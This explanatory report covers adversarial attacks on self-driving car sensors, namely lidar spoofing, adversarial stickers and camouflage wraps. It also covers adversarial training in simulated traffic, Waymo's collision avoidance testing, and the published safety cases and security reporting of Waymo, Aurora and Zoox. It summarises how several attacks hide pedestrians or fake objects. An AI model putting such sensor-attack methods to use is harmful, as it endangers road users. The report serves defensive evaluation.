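Suppose a laser hides a pedestrian from the lidar 90% of the time, and the camera independently misses the pedestrian 10% of the time. If the car brakes when either sensor detects the pedestrian, it misses the pedestrian 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1). If it brakes only when both do, it misses the pedestrian 91% of the time. The first rule misses fewer pedestrians, but it also lets an attacker stop the car by faking an object in one sensor. Real systems weigh the evidence in more complicated ways, but they face the same trade-off.

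Researchers often recommend sensor fusion without testing it. Khan and colleagues found that only seven of the 48 studies investigated attacks on combined sensors, and only four of those coordinated attacks across several sensors. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests eight camera attacks and three radar attacks, but only on recorded driving data.

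Khan and colleagues also simulated an attack on a camera and a lidar together. They pasted pictures of pedestrians into recorded street scenes and added matching lidar points, and the software detected the nonexistent people with high confidence. This is not very surprising, since they had designed the false data to resemble a real pedestrian's. Producing that data from the roadside would be harder, because an attacker would have to synchronise two devices to within about 50 milliseconds and overcome sunlight and the infrared filters in car cameras. The simulation includes none of these obstacles.

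Consistency checks can help even when they use only one type of sensor. Sahu and colleagues built a detector that compares the overlapping views of three cameras and looks for abrupt changes between successive images. This suits interference that distorts the picture, but it would probably not catch an altered sign, which looks the same to every camera and stays in place. The researchers trained and tested the detector on the same three attacks, so it might miss a new one.

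A map provides a different kind of check. If the map contains a stop sign, the car can still use that record when a sticker keeps its cameras from recognizing the sign. An unmapped stop sign may be fake, but the car cannot ignore every such sign, because road workers put up genuine ones. The map is also no help with pedestrians, and if an attacker has falsified the car's position, the car may check the wrong part of the map.

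Lidar makers can defend the sensor itself by randomizing the timing of its laser pulses, which defeats attacks that have to predict the scan, and by fingerprinting the pulses, which can block simpler attacks that hide objects. But makers introduced both features mainly to stop lidars from interfering with one another, and Sato and colleagues bypassed the fingerprinting on all three models they tested. On one of them, an older and simpler attack was enough. A more complex fingerprint would need more laser pulses, and eye safety limits how much light a lidar can emit.

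Sato and colleagues point out that their attack leaves a distinctive random pattern in the lidar data, which software should be able to recognise. They suggest that the car could then slow down. Slowing down is sensible for one car, but it gives an attacker an easy way to hold up traffic. A developer can reduce this problem by letting the car continue slowly on its remaining sensors, if they are good enough for the road. Training the model on adversarial examples is another defence, but it does not restore data that a laser has removed.

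### How much of this applies to robotaxis?

Recorded data let researchers try many attacks with little effort, but the recording does not change when the car makes a mistake. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports that a printed patch raised the collision rate of two driving models from 16.7% to 33.3% on one recorded drive. Those rates equal one in six and two in six, so they may reflect only a handful of scenes. Neither model left the road or drove the wrong way. A simulator lets the car respond, but it cannot reproduce every effect of light and weather.

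Attacks can succeed less often on physical objects than in simulation. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026), camouflage on a 1:18 scale model car fooled detection software 66% to 73% of the time, less often than in the simulator. The researchers attribute the drop to differences between the simulated and real scenes.

The table shows what might change between one setting and the next.

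| Setting | Example | What may change in the next setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | *Off the Rails* | The car can respond, and each response changes what it sees next |
| Small model cars | Nguyen and colleagues | Higher speeds, more sensors and better software |
| Open-source driving software | Sato and colleagues' Autoware test | Commercial software with its own safeguards |
| Production driver assistance | Wang and colleagues | Detailed maps, lidar and radar, but no human driver to correct mistakes |
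| Level 4 fleets | None of the experiments in this section | – |

The stickers that Wang and colleagues tested generally did worse on production cars than on laboratory models. But the two that worked on a production car did so on every run, although the papers that introduced them had reported success rates below 50% on unfamiliar models. A developer therefore cannot dismiss an attack because its average success rate elsewhere is low. The attack may still fool one type of car every time, and a robotaxi fleet consists of thousands of cars with the same software.

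Before publishing their results, Sato and colleagues warned companies that use lidar in Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. They acknowledge that robotaxis such as Waymo's may have countermeasures. Waymo's cars also have cameras and radar, which could well detect a pedestrian the lidar missed, but this experiment did not measure how often they would. Waymo's published release criteria contain no numerical targets, so outsiders do not know how reliably a car must resist deception before the company approves its software.

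A developer could test the effect of these attacks by repeating them on a closed track with a complete vehicle, first on one sensor and then on several together. It could measure how far away the car detected a dummy pedestrian and whether it stopped in time, then compare the results with runs without an attack. It could publish the results without helping attackers much by leaving out which sensor was the weakest, much as Wang and colleagues reported results for four production cars without revealing which was which.

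## Adversarial training and worst-case traffic tests

Developers can train driving software on altered signs and laser signals known to fool it, and on simulated traffic that an algorithm has steered towards a collision. In academic experiments, training on such traffic has cut crash rates in simulation by roughly a quarter to a third. Waymo's published release tests instead use a fixed collection of dangerous encounters and judge the software against the standard of an attentive human driver.

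### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, written θ, to make the average loss small. Adversarial training adds an opponent, an algorithm that may change each input within set limits. The developer then tries to solve this problem:

choose θ to minimise the average of [the largest L(f(x + d), y) that any allowed d can cause]

As before, x is the input, d the change, y the correct answer and L the loss. The model f now depends on θ. Mathematicians call this a min-max problem, because the developer minimises what the opponent maximises. In practice the two sides take turns:

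1. Take a batch of training examples.
2. Keep θ fixed and search for the change to each example that raises the loss most.
3. Keep those changes fixed and adjust θ to lower the loss on the altered examples.
4. Repeat with new changes, since the old ones lose their effect as the model learns.

If the search for the worst change takes ten steps, each update of the model needs about eleven times as much computation as usual. The search can also miss the worst change, so a model that resists one search may still fail against a better one.

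In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried a single round of adversarial training on software that locates vehicles using six cameras. They designed a printed wrap that hides a car from the software. In a simulator, the wrap cut one model's detection score from 0.618 to 0.191, where 1 is perfect. They then trained the model on 500 simulated samples of the wrapped car, and its score on wrapped cars rose to 0.615. A smaller model's score fell from 0.721 to 0.285 and recovered only to 0.479 after training.

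The defence is probably weaker than these results suggest. The researchers did not design a new wrap to fool the retrained models, as a real attacker could. They also did not report how well those models detect cars with normal paint, so any loss of accuracy there is unknown. One model scored higher on wrapped cars after training (0.614) than it had on normal cars before (0.509), which suggests that some of the recovery came from extra training on simulated images. The wrap also worked on a full-size Audi, hiding it from three unfamiliar models about 51% of the time, but the researchers tested the retrained models only in simulation.

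Training against attacks can also pull driving software away from sensible ordinary behaviour. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) constrains this drift. Its software resisted three kinds of disturbance, including random noise, better than the alternatives.

### Steering other cars towards a collision

In simulated traffic, the opponent changes what other road users do instead of what the sensors report. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, put the problem this way:

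choose π to maximise [the lowest J(π, f) that any f in F can cause]

Here π is the driving policy, the rule the software uses to turn what it observes into steering and braking. f is the behaviour of the surrounding traffic, and F is the set of behaviours that count as realistic. J is the software's total score, which rises with progress towards the destination and falls after a collision. Maximising the lowest score is the same kind of problem as minimising the greatest loss.

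The researchers used 500 nine-second scenes from recordings that Waymo publishes for research. They kept the first second of each scene and used a traffic-prediction model to generate 32 paths that one other vehicle might take next. They compared each path with the software's five most recent drives through the scene. A path's rating was roughly its predicted probability multiplied by the chance that the other vehicle would hit the software's car, reduced slightly for later collisions.

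Suppose the prediction model gives a cut-in a probability of 20%, and the cut-in would have hit the car in two of five equally likely drives. Its score is the product of the two, 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. A wild swerve that would have hit the car in all five drives, but has a probability of only 1%, scores 0.01, so the opponent chooses the cut-in. The software drives the altered scene and learns from the result, and the opponent then chooses its next path against the software's updated behaviour.

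Choosing a path took about 3 seconds per scene, compared with 153 seconds for STRIVE, an earlier method. This speed made it practical to keep updating the attacks during training. The table compares four ways of training the same software, all tested on 100 scenes not used in training.

| Traffic used in training | Crashes, ordinary traffic | Route completed, ordinary traffic | Crashes, adversarial traffic | Route completed, adversarial traffic |
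|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 19.9% | 72.9% | 43.3% | 63.5% |
| Attacks from hand-written rules | 15.6% | 62.4% | 30.3% | 56.7% |
| Attacks chosen before training | 17.2% | 68.9% | 37.0% | 63.5% |
| Attacks updated during training | 13.4% | 72.5% | 28.2% | 67.6% |

Training on updated attacks led to the fewest crashes and barely affected performance in ordinary traffic. Training on hand-written attacks also reduced crashes, but the software completed about ten percentage points less of its route. Zhang and colleagues attribute this drop to over-cautious driving, which can itself reduce collisions.

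Even the best version of the research software crashed in about one in seven ordinary scenes. It was tested in a simple simulator, and its crash rates don't measure the safety of Waymo's cars, even though the recordings came from Waymo. The opponent controlled only vehicles, not pedestrians or cyclists.

### When the opponent cannot lose

A car that travels at 15 m/s (34 mph), takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 26.25 metres to stop. It covers 7.5 metres before it starts to brake and 18.75 metres while braking (15² ÷ (2 × 6)). An opponent that can drop an obstacle less than 26.25 metres ahead of the car will always cause a crash, unless the car has room to swerve.

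If every crash gets the same penalty, the software can learn little about emergency braking from a scene where a crash is unavoidable. With the obstacle 20 metres away, a car that brakes correctly hits it at 8.7 m/s and one that never brakes hits it at 15 m/s. Braking correctly removes two thirds of the impact energy but doesn't reduce the penalty. If the penalty depended on the severity of the crash, the software could still learn some of the benefit of braking.

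However, the software can learn to drive slowly everywhere. If the opponent may place obstacles 15 metres ahead, the fastest safe speed is about 10.7 m/s (24 mph). At 5 metres, it falls to 5.3 m/s (12 mph). The rules for the opponent therefore affect how fast the car will drive even on an empty street.

Even if the other driver must behave plausibly, the car might still face a crash it cannot avoid, such as being hit from behind by a driver coming out of its blind spot. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires that at least one possible driving policy could get through the scene safely.

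Nobody can check every possible driving policy, so the researchers treated a scene as unsolvable if a rule-based expert driver crashed in it, and they trained the opponent to favor other scenes. The number of unsolvable scenes fell from over 600 to about 20, while the attacking cars' paths stayed about as varied as before. The method also predicts which scenes the current software will fail and uses those more often. Together, these changes cut training steps by up to 40.6%, with fewer collisions in both ordinary and adversarial traffic.

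This definition depends on the expert. A better driver might survive a scene that the expert fails, and discarding that scene would lose a useful lesson. The expert also has privileged information, so it may avoid hazards that a real car's sensors would detect too late.

### Do the gains carry over to new attacks?

Software could learn to beat one opponent without becoming safer in general. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents a method called ADV-0 and tests this directly. ADV-0's opponent aims to choose paths according to this rule:

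chance of choosing a path ∝ (its probability in ordinary traffic) × exp(−J/τ)

J is again the software's score, and a lower τ makes the opponent favour harmful paths more strongly. If a swerve is a thousand times rarer than a cut-in, the opponent chooses the two equally often only if the swerve lowers the score by 6.9τ more than the cut-in does. At very low values of τ, the opponent nearly always picks the most harmful path, and the software learned less well than at a moderate 0.1. The software also did worse than at 0.1 when τ was 5.0 and the opponent's choice was close to random.

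The researchers trained software in four ways and tested each version on five kinds of traffic. The table gives crash rates, averaged over six learning algorithms.

| Training | Ordinary traffic | Rule-based attacks | Zhang and colleagues' attacks | SAGE attacks | ADV-0 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 20.9% | 31.0% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 37.4% |
| Rule-based attacks | 20.1% | 27.9% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 33.1% |
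| Zhang and colleagues' method | 18.3% | 26.1% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 33.2% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 21.7% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 28.9% |

None of the four versions trained on SAGE, another method of generating attacks. Training with ADV-0 still reduced crashes under SAGE attacks by 7.6 percentage points, nearly as much as under ADV-0's own attacks (8.5 points). The software's crash rate in ordinary traffic also fell by about a quarter, and it completed more of its route. This is good evidence that the software learned more than how to avoid ADV-0's attacks.

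Zhang and colleagues' method reduced crashes in ordinary traffic by 2.6 points here, compared with 6.5 in the original experiment. The difference may be because the original result came from a single learning algorithm. Developers should probably expect a new method's gains to shrink when other researchers test it.

In unusually dangerous scenes from real recordings, ADV-0 also reduced the near-miss rate from 89.5% to 63.5% when the other cars could react. Two existing planning models crashed about a quarter less often after further training with ADV-0, though the researchers report some loss of efficiency.

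The ADV-0 paper also proves a lower limit on the software's score in real traffic, but the limit is too loose to be much use. It equals the score in adversarial traffic minus a penalty that grows with D, a measure of how far the generated traffic departs from ordinary traffic. With a common setting for weighing future rewards (a discount factor of 0.99), the penalty is about 140 × √D times the highest attainable score, so the limit is useful only if D is below about 0.00005. The evidence for ADV-0 is therefore experimental, and it comes from one simulator.

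In *Driving in Corner Case* (2025), tests based on more than 500 real driving segments showed that two publicly available driving models did notably worse when nearby cars cut in or braked suddenly. The method in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) alternates between training the attacker and the driver, but the experiments cover only a simulated left turn across traffic.

All these attacks change how other vehicles behave, so a car's resistance to a new kind of cut-in is poor evidence that it would resist a false stop sign. Using ordinary traffic to decide what is plausible also means that the opponent will rarely imitate people who set out to trap a robotaxi, because they are almost absent from the recordings.

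### Waymo's collision avoidance testing

Waymo tests its software on situations where another road user does something surprising and the car must brake or swerve urgently. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the tests that preceded the driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. Favarò and colleagues confirm that collision avoidance testing was still one of Waymo's release criteria in 2025.

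Waymo's staff build the scenarios from crash records, videos of near misses, the company's own driving data and knowledge of how its system works. They act out many of the scenarios on a closed track and record the sensor data. They can then change another road user's speed or position in the recording to make the encounter harder. In one scenario, a pedestrian jumps from the back of a double-parked truck into the car's path. In another, somebody suddenly breaks away from a crowd. When staging a scene would be too dangerous or impractical, staff simulate the whole scene.

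Each new version of the software then drives the scenarios in simulation, and Waymo compares it with a model of an unimpaired human driver who is watching the conflict. The model's response time depends on how quickly the danger develops, and Waymo sets a stricter standard for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, the model prevented 84% of the serious injury risk when responding to somebody else's mistake. The standard is demanding because no real driver watches the road all the time, and because the model is scored on the best result from braking, swerving left or swerving right, whereas a person would have to choose one.

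Waymo deals with unsolvable scenes by choosing scenarios that can distinguish a good response from a poor one. For example, a car that needs 26.25 metres to stop with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds would need 33.75 metres with a reaction time of one second. Only the faster driver would stop in time for an obstacle 30 metres away, while both would hit one at 20 metres and both would stop for one at 50. Waymo similarly varies the model's response time and adds scenarios to any group whose results do not clearly change.

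The set for San Francisco and Phoenix contained over 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, and 48% involved a pedestrian or cyclist. In each group, the software had to have no more collisions than the model, and no more collisions likely to cause serious injury. A collision counted as likely to cause serious injury if the predicted chance was at least 5% for a collision between vehicles, or at least 1.5% for one with a child pedestrian.

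Waymo reported that its software met these criteria but did not publish the number of collisions for either the software or the model, so outsiders cannot tell whether it passed narrowly or easily. Grouping scenarios can also hide individual failures. For example, if the software crashes in 14 of a group's scenarios and the model crashes in 16, the software passes, even if the model would have avoided 5 of those 14 crashes.

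For each new driverless launch, Waymo checks its simulator by repeating about 70 scenarios on a track with soft dummies. The simulator must predict at least as many collisions as occur on the track. The check covers only a small part of the scenario set, and the dummies represent pedestrians and cyclists, so it is weaker evidence about high-speed conflicts with other vehicles.

A bigger weakness is incomplete coverage. Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a test driver had taken over, and its existing scenarios did not cover 106 of them (25%). Nearly half of these involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in ways that Waymo's staff had not anticipated. Waymo added new scenarios, but the review suggests that a large collection can still miss fairly ordinary events.

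An algorithm that searched for the current software's weaknesses might have found some of those gaps sooner. Kusano and colleagues accept that such searches are useful for finding new failures. They chose a fixed set because it lets Waymo compare one release with the next, and they say Waymo uses other simulations to look for unknown problems. This is reasonable for a release test, since a score means little if the test changes every time. But developers can gradually tune their software to a fixed set, and keeping some scenarios hidden from them would guard against that.

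The tests leave out sensor failures, which Waymo assesses separately. They probably also exclude situations like the freeway incidents of 2026, which involved closed lanes rather than surprising moves by other road users.

### Searching for rare, high-injury situations

Waymo's high-severity criterion is broader because it includes dangerous situations that the car itself starts. Favarò and colleagues say the company looks at how many of the reasonably foreseeable high-injury scenarios it has covered, how often it still discovers new ones, and how the software performs in them. Staff sort the scenarios by type of conflict and use the results to find gaps.

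The discovery rate is a sensible thing to measure, and a standard statistical method could estimate it. If 1,000 reviewed events include 20 kinds of situation that occurred exactly once, about 2% of future events (20 ÷ 1,000) should be of a kind not yet recorded. Waymo has not explained how it calculates its own rate or what rate it would accept.

The estimate works only if future events resemble past ones, which may not be the case when a prankster invents a new way to trap a car. Waymo also prioritizes scenarios above an undisclosed frequency, so a new hostile act might receive little attention until several people have copied it.

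### Learned simulators

Older simulators depend on programmers to specify the roads and the behaviour of traffic, while a learned simulator generates scenes from patterns in its training data. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, which adapts Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes. Waymo's model produces camera images and lidar data. Engineers can alter the road layout, the weather and the behaviour of other road users, or simulate a different continuation of a real recording. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a wrong-way driver that the car evades.

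Waymo uses simulation for training as well as testing. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the driving software receives rewards and penalties for its actions in simulated traffic, and another model, the Critic, evaluates its driving. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that the company also trains on rare situations in generated worlds. This resembles adversarial training, but Waymo does not describe an opponent that learns to defeat the current version of its software, which would be more systematic than having engineers choose difficult scenes.

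The driving software, the simulator and the Critic all come from the same underlying model. Waymo presents this as a strength, and improvements to the shared model may well help all three, but an error in it could also affect all three. If the model underestimates how suddenly children run into the road, the simulator may generate few such cases, the software may be unprepared for them, and the Critic may not flag the problem. Track tests and real driving data are important partly because they do not come from that model.

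It is also unclear how much generated scenes count in a release decision. Waymo says it deploys new software only after its safety review finds no unreasonable risk. In August, Waymo (2026) wrote that AI is "only as effective as the governance that evaluates it". Waymo does not say in either statement whether it would release software that passes the collision avoidance tests but crashes in a generated scene.

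Other developers have described similar tools. Waabi, which develops driverless trucks, comes closest to claiming a full adversarial loop. When it unveiled its simulator in 2022, it said the simulator creates scenarios to stress-test the driving software and teaches the software to learn from its mistakes. In October 2025, Tesla described a learned simulator that can produce new hazards and be used for both training and testing. Aurora has long tested its software on many variations of the same simulated encounter.

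Some of the public work is research, including a model for generating traffic scenes that Zoox researchers published in 2023 and STRIVE, which NVIDIA researchers helped develop. NVIDIA also supplies simulation tools to other companies, which make their own release decisions. A research paper or product launch shows that a company has a method, but to show that the method affects which software reaches the road, the company would need to publish something like Waymo's collision avoidance criterion, preferably with the scores.

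### People who block or provoke the cars

In a clip posted online in September 2026, a man hides behind a pole and jumps out in front of a Tesla Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. He runs alongside it and tries again. The car stops each time, according to Carscoops' *PSA*, but a Jeep stuck behind it has to change lanes.

Other drivers can also be hostile. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes a driver who swerved in front of a Waymo car and braked hard although the road ahead was clear, behavior the paper calls "consistent with antagonistic motive". A test driver took over from the Waymo system. When Waymo simulated the event without the takeover, its car braked fully and touched the other vehicle at 1 mph. This was one of 47 real or simulated contacts in 6.1 million miles.

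Waymo's collision avoidance tests cover much of the physical problem, because the car has to brake for a person who steps out from behind a truck, whatever the person's motive. But Kusano and colleagues exclude the risk that another driver hits the car after it has stopped, which was the main danger to the Jeep. Someone who provokes a sudden stop may hurt a third person in this way without being hit themselves.

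Blocking is harder to test as a driving skill. A car that stands still while people surround it does not collide with anything, so it does well on a collision score. Waymo has a separate release criterion for improper stops and stranded cars, but neither its published description nor the account of the collision avoidance tests includes a test in which people deliberately block the car or repeatedly provoke it.

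An adversarial opponent can learn on its own to block a car. ADV-0's opponent is trained to lower the driving software's whole score, so it sometimes made the car stall at a junction instead of crash. Training on this could be dangerous if pedestrians were in the way, because software rewarded for progress might learn to edge towards them until they moved. A developer would have to forbid that and reward safer responses, such as backing away when the road behind is clear or calling for help.

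Waymo could stage a blockade on a closed track and measure how long the car takes to get help and how long a passenger has to wait. Any movement towards the people outside would count as a failure.

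## What the published safety reports contain

Waymo, Aurora and Zoox have each published long explanations of how they decide that a vehicle is safe enough for the road. These explanations give far more detail about methods than about results, and the least detail about security. The cybersecurity chapters in Waymo's and Aurora's safety reports contain no test results. Zoox's article introducing its safety case framework (2026) does not mention cybersecurity.

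### Who the documents are for

In 2017 the US Department of Transportation issued guidance listing twelve safety elements and encouraged developers to publish a voluntary safety self-assessment (VSSA) describing how they handle each one. The elements are system safety, the operational design domain (ODD), detection of objects and events, fallback to a minimal risk condition, validation methods, the interface between people and the vehicle, cybersecurity, crashworthiness, behaviour after a crash, data recording, consumer education, and compliance with the law.

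No official has to approve a VSSA, so a developer can cover cybersecurity in one paragraph of stated intentions and still say it has addressed all twelve elements. Companies still use the format. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment 2026* (2026) describes a Safety Review Board of company leaders that oversees cybersecurity, operations and product design.

Developers also produce other kinds of document, for different readers.

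| Document | Main readers | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| VSSA | The public, journalists, local officials | The company has a stated approach to each topic |
| Safety framework | Engineers, other developers | Which methods the company uses and who makes the decisions |
| Safety case | The company's own approvers, auditors | Whether the vehicle is acceptably safe, if the reader can examine the evidence |
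| Crash statistics | Researchers, insurers, regulators | How often the vehicles crashed on the roads they used |
| Plans filed with authorities | Police, firefighters, licensing staff | The company has prepared instructions for emergencies |
| Recall reports | Regulators, the public | The vehicles had a particular defect |

Companies use "framework" to mean different things. At Waymo it means the principles, methods and decision-making rules that staff follow. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes using the safety case to test whether the framework works, and crash data to check later whether the predictions were accurate. Aurora's *Welcome to Safety Case 101* describes the company's framework as a master list of claims, from which Aurora builds a separate safety case for each use. Zoox uses the word for a public description of its method. None of the three has published a complete safety case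 with its evidence.

Filed plans are more practical. The Texas Department of Public Safety hosts a first-responder guide from Zoox (2025) that explains how to tell whether a test car is still in autonomous mode and how to disable and tow it. A firefighter can use the guide to deal with a stopped car, but it isn't evidence of how often cars will stop in the wrong place.

### Aurora's safety case, from claim to evidence

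A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Other industries adopted safety cases first, sometimes after a disaster. Lieu (2021), in a presentation for Aurora, lists the 1990 Cullen report, which recommended safety cases for the oil industry after a fire killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, applied the idea to driverless vehicles in 2020.

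At the top of Aurora's framework is the claim that its vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Aurora divides this into five branches:

- Proficient: the vehicle drives safely when everything works.
- Fail-safe: it stays safe when something breaks.
- Continuously improving: staff evaluate and resolve potential safety problems.
- Resilient: it stays safe despite "reasonably foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events".
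- Trustworthy: the company itself deserves trust.

Aurora's account of how it builds a safety case says there are hundreds of narrower claims and thousands of pieces of evidence below these. The company has published the top four levels of claims. One published claim, G3.1, is that Aurora measures and analyses safety performance indicators and uses them to monitor safety. Aurora says the evidence for a claim might be a test result, a peer review, an audit or an assessment.

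Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) treats cybersecurity as part of resilience. The chain below starts from Aurora's published claims and a control it describes for limiting who can launch a truck in driverless mode. Steps 3 to 7 illustrate what a complete security argument might look like and are not Aurora's wording.

1. Top claim: Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe on public roads.
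2. Branch: they are resilient.
3. Security claim: nobody can launch a driverless truck without Aurora's permission.
4. Argument: only a short list of people can give the launch command, and the truck's computers check at start-up that their software is genuine.
5. Evidence: testers try to launch a truck with no login, with an ordinary employee's login and with altered software. Every attempt fails, and the testers repeat the attempts after each major change.
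6. Limits: the tests do not cover an authorised employee with bad intentions.
7. Counter-argument: Aurora could require two people to approve each launch. The case has to explain why it chose not to.

The last two steps come from Waymo's template. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, added columns for limitations and rejected alternatives because people who write a safety case tend to collect only the evidence that supports it. Step 6 is particularly useful for security because the writers must state which attackers they have left out.

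Aurora's report has plenty of material for step 4. Besides using the controls described earlier, the company trains its remote assistance staff to spot and report anything irregular. The report also mentions a risk assessment (TARA) and "periodic external assessments", but does not name the assessors or give their findings. In a conference paper, Aurora calls a claim without evidence "baseless". By that standard, the company's public security argument is incomplete, because outsiders have the claims but not the evidence.

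It is also unclear whether the resilience claim covers deliberate attacks. Aurora divides foreseeable misuse into usability errors, such as those caused by fatigue or inexperience, and errors in the design of the system. A deliberate attack on a truck fits neither category, and "unavoidable events" is an odd description of an attack that better security might have stopped. Aurora clearly considers attackers in its chapter on cybersecurity, so the gap is probably only in the wording. But an assessor working through the claims one by one would need a claim that mentions attacks explicitly.

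Some researchers favour a separate argument that a vehicle is secure. *Requirements for a Cybersecurity Case Approach*, by Cobos, Ruddle and Sabaliauskaite, discusses a "cybersecurity case" modelled on the safety case. It would need more frequent revision than most safety arguments, because a newly published attack can defeat a computer that hasn't changed, while brakes that passed a test last year will probably pass it again.

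The 2025 report is the fourth edition of Aurora's Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA). Its explanation of a safety case is almost word for word the same as in the 2022 *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*, and a reader has to compare the two to find out what has changed. Aurora published the 2025 report before its trucks began driverless service, when the safety case for the route between Dallas and Houston was nearly complete. The report therefore contains predictions about driverless trucks and no record of how they performed. TÜV SÜD, the one outside auditor it names, audited Aurora's safety management system and not its resistance to attack.

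### Waymo's reports from 2017 to 2025

Waymo's 2017 safety report was the first from any developer of driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*. In the 2020 edition, Waymo set out to address all twelve elements of the federal guidance. About two pages concern cybersecurity. They include six principles:

- build software that staff can verify
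- encrypt and verify communications
- model threats and rank them
- give critical systems more than one layer of security
- update software promptly
- limit communication between critical systems

Waymo based its practices on Google's security processes, with guidance from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, and from the industry's Auto-ISAC.

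These principles are sensible, but a reader cannot tell from them how well Waymo's cars would withstand an attack. The report also dates from when Waymo's service was much smaller. By September 2020, Waymo had driven over 20 million miles autonomously, only 74,000 of them driverless.

In the report, Waymo uses "fuzzing" to mean changing the speed of simulated vehicles and the timing of traffic lights to see whether its car still finds a safe gap. Security testers use the same word for sending a computer many malformed messages. A company may do none of this security testing even if it fuzzes its simulations extensively.

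A methodology paper followed in October 2020 for readers who wanted more engineering detail. It introduced the Safety Board, a group of executives who resolve safety issues.

In 2023 Waymo explained how it structures its safety case. For each acceptance criterion, a condition that a release must meet, staff have to show that the criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the automated driving system (ADS) meets it. Separating these claims is useful because software can pass a test that was too easy. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues call their publication "a methods paper, not a results paper". Its worked example is collision avoidance, so it does not show how Waymo would argue either claim for cybersecurity.

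Two years later, Favarò and colleagues published the twelve criteria themselves:

1. System safety: staff look for hazards in the vehicle, its driving and its operation, and reduce any risk above a set target.
2. Cybersecurity: staff weigh the feasibility of attacks against the harm they could do.
3. Verification and validation: every requirement has a measurable test, and staff assess the risk of any requirement that has not passed.
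4. Collision avoidance testing: the ADS has to match a model of an attentive driver when other people cause a conflict.
5. Predicted collision risk: staff compare expected collisions per million miles, by severity, with a human benchmark.
6. Impeded progress: staff compare rates of improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars with targets.
7. Rules of the road: the ADS has to reach minimum scores in groups of tests, and meet targets for the most important rules.
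8. Vulnerable road users: staff bring together the results that involve pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists.
9. High-severity assessment: staff examine situations that could cause serious injuries.
10. Conservative severity estimates: staff judge each software bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause.
11. Risk management: any risk that stays above "very low" goes onto a list of issues with deadlines.
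12. Field safety: staff monitor the service after release and can suspend all or part of it.

Criteria 4 and 5 are based on a comparison with human drivers, which gives Waymo a starting point for setting a target. Cybersecurity has no equivalent, because a human driver cannot be hacked and "no worse than an ordinary connected car" would be a poor standard for a vehicle with nobody at the wheel. This makes a security target harder to set, and makes it more important for outsiders to know what target Waymo has chosen.

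The sixth criterion could miss the kind of disruption an attacker might want. Waymo's example of a measure is the duration of stops, adjusted for how much the cars drive. An average like this doesn't show whether the stops all happened in one city on one evening. A separate limit on how many cars may be stuck in one area at once would address this.

### How Waymo approves a release

Each method has an expert owner who recommends targets and writes a report on the new release. A steering committee of senior technical and management leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then approves or rejects the targets and the release.

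Favarò and colleagues say that Waymo fixes its targets before each evaluation begins. This is good practice because it stops staff from lowering a target after a disappointing result. People who do not run the tests write Waymo's safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. However, all of these people work for Waymo, and outsiders cannot confirm that the targets stayed the same because they are secret.

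Besides deciding whether to release the software, the board can roll it out gradually, limit the conditions in which the cars drive, cap the fleet's total mileage and divide that mileage among cities. These limits work well for ordinary crashes, because a fleet that drives half as far should have roughly half as many.

Mileage limits do much less against attackers. Halving the mileage does not halve the chance that an attacker finds a flaw in the update server, and a flaw there would still affect every car. Releasing updates in stages is more useful, because a harmful update would reach only a few cars at first. This works only if the attacker cannot skip the stages.

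### Zoox's single number

Zoox began publishing safety reports in 2018. Its *Safety Report Volume 2* (2021) concentrates on the design of the vehicle and leaves software and operations to later reports. The company has since published a volume on operational safety. Unlike any of Waymo's papers, Zoox's August 2026 framework reduces the safety of the whole service to a single measure.

Zoox measures safety by the predicted number of miles per collision, with separate figures for injuries and deaths. It adds the risks from the driving software, the vehicle and its operations. Suppose, for illustration, that it expects the software to cause one injury per million miles, vehicle faults one per 10 million, and operational mistakes one per 20 million. The total is 1.15 injuries per million miles (1 + 0.1 + 0.05), or about one every 870,000 miles. Zoox updates the estimate before any change that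 could affect safety and checks that it still meets the target.

Favarò and colleagues at Waymo write that a fully quantitative total of risks from such different sources is "not currently achievable", so Waymo's leaders weigh the twelve criteria by judgement. Qi Hommes, the Zoox vice president in charge of system design, takes the opposite view. "We add all the risk up," Hommes said, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). Hommes earlier contributed to Waymo's 2020 methodology paper.

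The two approaches differ less in practice than this suggests. Zoox accepts that its total gives little information about very rare emergencies, so it also requires the car to do at least as well as a human driver in a separate set of simulated emergencies. It tracks near misses and traffic offences too. The total is useful for comparing one release with the next, but it is not a precise forecast.

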